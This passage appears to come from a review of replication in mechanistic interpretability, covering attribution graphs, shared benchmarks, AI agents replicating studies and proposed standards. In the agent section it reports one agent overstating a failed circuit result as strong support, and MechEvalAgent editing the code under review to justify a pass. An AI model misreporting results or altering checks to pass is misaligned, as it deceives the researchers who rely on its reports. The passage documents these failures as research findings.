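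Several organizations recently rebuilt the same method, attribution graphs. These graphs show which features influenced which others as a model processed one prompt. The features usually come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Anthropic published the method in 2025, and EleutherAI, Goodfire and participants in an Anthropic fellowship each wrote their own version of the software. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reported on these replications in August of that year.

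The new versions reproduced many of the original findings on other models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", alongside a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Since three groups wrote separate code, a bug in Anthropic's program can't easily explain such results. The groups were not independent in origin (Lindsey and Ameisen had led the original work), but that hardly matters for catching bugs.

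It matters more that all the versions relied on transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers. A fourth group with its own transcoders would probably find the lookup table too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) made a more useful change by repeating one of Anthropic's case studies with the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. It got analogous results, so the transcoder probably didn't create the finding in that case.

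In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested its version on a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's transcoder had nearly 590,000 features, and some of the most influential ones did promote large numbers. But one of them could wrongly promote 62 after a starting year of 90, and another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

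Goodfire concluded that the results validate the method's ability to find interesting structure, and it also noted the differences. Both statements are fair, but without a failure criterion, a reader could also call the promotion of 62 after 90 a failed replication. Goodfire could reply that it chose the features from a single prompt about 1711, whereas the earlier researchers combined many prompts. The result would be easier to interpret if Goodfire had written down in advance how closely the features should match the known neurons.

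A shared competition can apply such a criterion to every team. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one where four teams submitted ten methods. The organizers set the tasks, chose four language models and scored the entries on private test data. Three of the teams looked for circuits, and one measure compared the circuits' behaviour with the full model's, where 0 was a perfect match. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name in GPT-2, each team's best method scored 0.02, while random circuits scored 0.75. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, two of the teams scored 0.02 or better and the third scored 0.57. Testing only on GPT-2 would not have revealed this difference.

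Teams can get good scores without finding the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues' two Llama circuits had similar error rates but only three connections in common. The competition's results include a column for InterpBench, a partly artificial network built for testing such methods, but no submitted method has a score in it.

### Replication by AI agents

AI agents make it possible to repeat studies with much less human effort. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three agent systems the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and barred them from the papers and their code. Each system had to design and run its own experiments. Human experts scored the work on its use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist, the researchers' own system, scored between 83% and 92% on these four criteria, about 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code, Anthropic's coding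 agent, and 31 to 38 above an earlier system called AI Scientist.

These scores measure how carefully the systems worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A system could contradict a paper and still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. The systems also had access to the originally reported results, and some of the papers may have been in the underlying models' training data. A better test would mix in false claims, such as a paper's claim with the direction of the effect reversed. If the systems confirmed those about as often as the original claims, their confirmations would not be evidence that a claim is true.

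In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to replicate a well-known finding about how GPT-2 completes sentences with names. The agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, but the agent reported that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorized the published conclusion.

They found that case with MechEvalAgent, a system that checks research by running the code. It examined 30 pieces of work: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by agents, and ten sets of code written by people. More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility. The standard was strict, since one failed checklist item in any of three runs was enough. Many failures were ordinary software problems, but others were more serious. One agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples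 without saying so, and using all of them changed the value from 0.66 to 0.72.

Human reviewers working from the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found 51 that the reviewers had missed. The 20 that only the reviewers caught included a figure that the agent had presented as an average over several tasks but that came from only one. MechEvalAgent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the code it was checking to justify a pass.

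Whether such agents count as several teams depends on the error in question. Ten runs of one agent can expose a result that came from an unlucky sample or a one-off coding mistake. They are much less likely to expose a misconception in the underlying model. If $n$ estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is worth only as much as the average of

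$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between different companies' models on forecasting questions. At that level, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and any number of models is worth at most 1.3. The figure for interpretability experiments may be quite different, but agents that share a model should have more errors in common than agents that don't.

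The shared model can also affect the judging. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code alone. In the Mechanist comparison, Claude Code ran on one Claude model and another Claude model was one of the judges. Human experts and a GPT model, however, ranked the systems in the same order. It seems safest to treat agents built on one model as one team that has repeated its experiment. Using a different company's model adds some independence, and having a person write the failure criterion and check the central code probably adds more.

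### Proposals for common standards

Several proposals from 2026 would make it easier to see what teams have in common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers who make a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it. They would then test each assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the inserted value does not activate a parallel route that the model normally leaves unused. If two teams list that assumption, a reader can see that their agreement depends on it.

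Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also found none in a second audit of 30 papers, but they checked only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The ten papers are better evidence, though the sample is small and not random.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a website where review would continue in public after a paper appears. Researchers would post and discuss replications, failed attempts and partial results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The motivating case is the dispute over networks trained on group operations, where it took a third paper to show why the first two disagreed. The site would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn readers when one of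 these turns out to be wrong. This would help reveal unpublished failures and common sources behind apparently separate results, neither of which shows up in a count of published successes. But the site would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have them yet.

Lee and colleagues require a claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could disprove it, which requires a stable feature, a predictable effect of changing that feature and a clear criterion for success. It is reproducible if the same explanation holds across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if people can use it to identify which inputs will cause trouble before anyone tries them.

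Their example of the second requirement also shows how teams can agree for a bad reason. Suppose all the doctors in a collection of text are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to men will look the same as one that responds to doctors. Any number of teams using that text could agree that a translation model picks the masculine form because of the person's profession. Testing one sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish the two explanations.

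### Cost, timing and definitions

Such rules can take a lot of work to follow. Taylor's blue team had 280 person-hours across a practice round and the two phases of the final game, not counting its preparation or the red team's work. Few findings deserve that much effort. Other checks take less. Bai's human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and one of Karvonen's investigations costs about one or two dollars. AuditBench's models are public, so other teams don't need to make their own. It would be sensible to ask everyone for stated assumptions and working code, and to keep blind tests for methods that people intend to rely on, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release.

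Another objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting without standards, and they want guidelines that are minimal and easy to revise. Lin and Liu reply that they only ask researchers to state what their experiments already assume. That is a good defence of disclosure, which would hardly restrict anyone. The objection is stronger against a compulsory benchmark. If every team had to optimise the same score and it turned out to be flawed, the standard would have led them all into the same error, much as the readability score did for SAEs.

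The hardest objection is that nobody can define the rules precisely enough. Lin and Liu's two coders agreed only weakly on whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions. Bai's human reviewers and MechEvalAgent disagreed about what counts as a new method or as redundant code. Authors could satisfy a rule with meaningless boilerplate, a risk Lin and Liu want reviewers to watch for. Lan and colleagues argue that judging a method by its practical results alone, as some people would therefore do, still requires someone to define a good result. For example, a model that steers well on one benchmark may fail on inputs the benchmark left out.

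The teams in a planned test only have to agree on what would count as failure in that test, as Taylor's red and blue teams did. They don't need a definition for the whole field. Anyone who thinks they chose the wrong criterion can say so before the results are in, or rerun the test with a better one.
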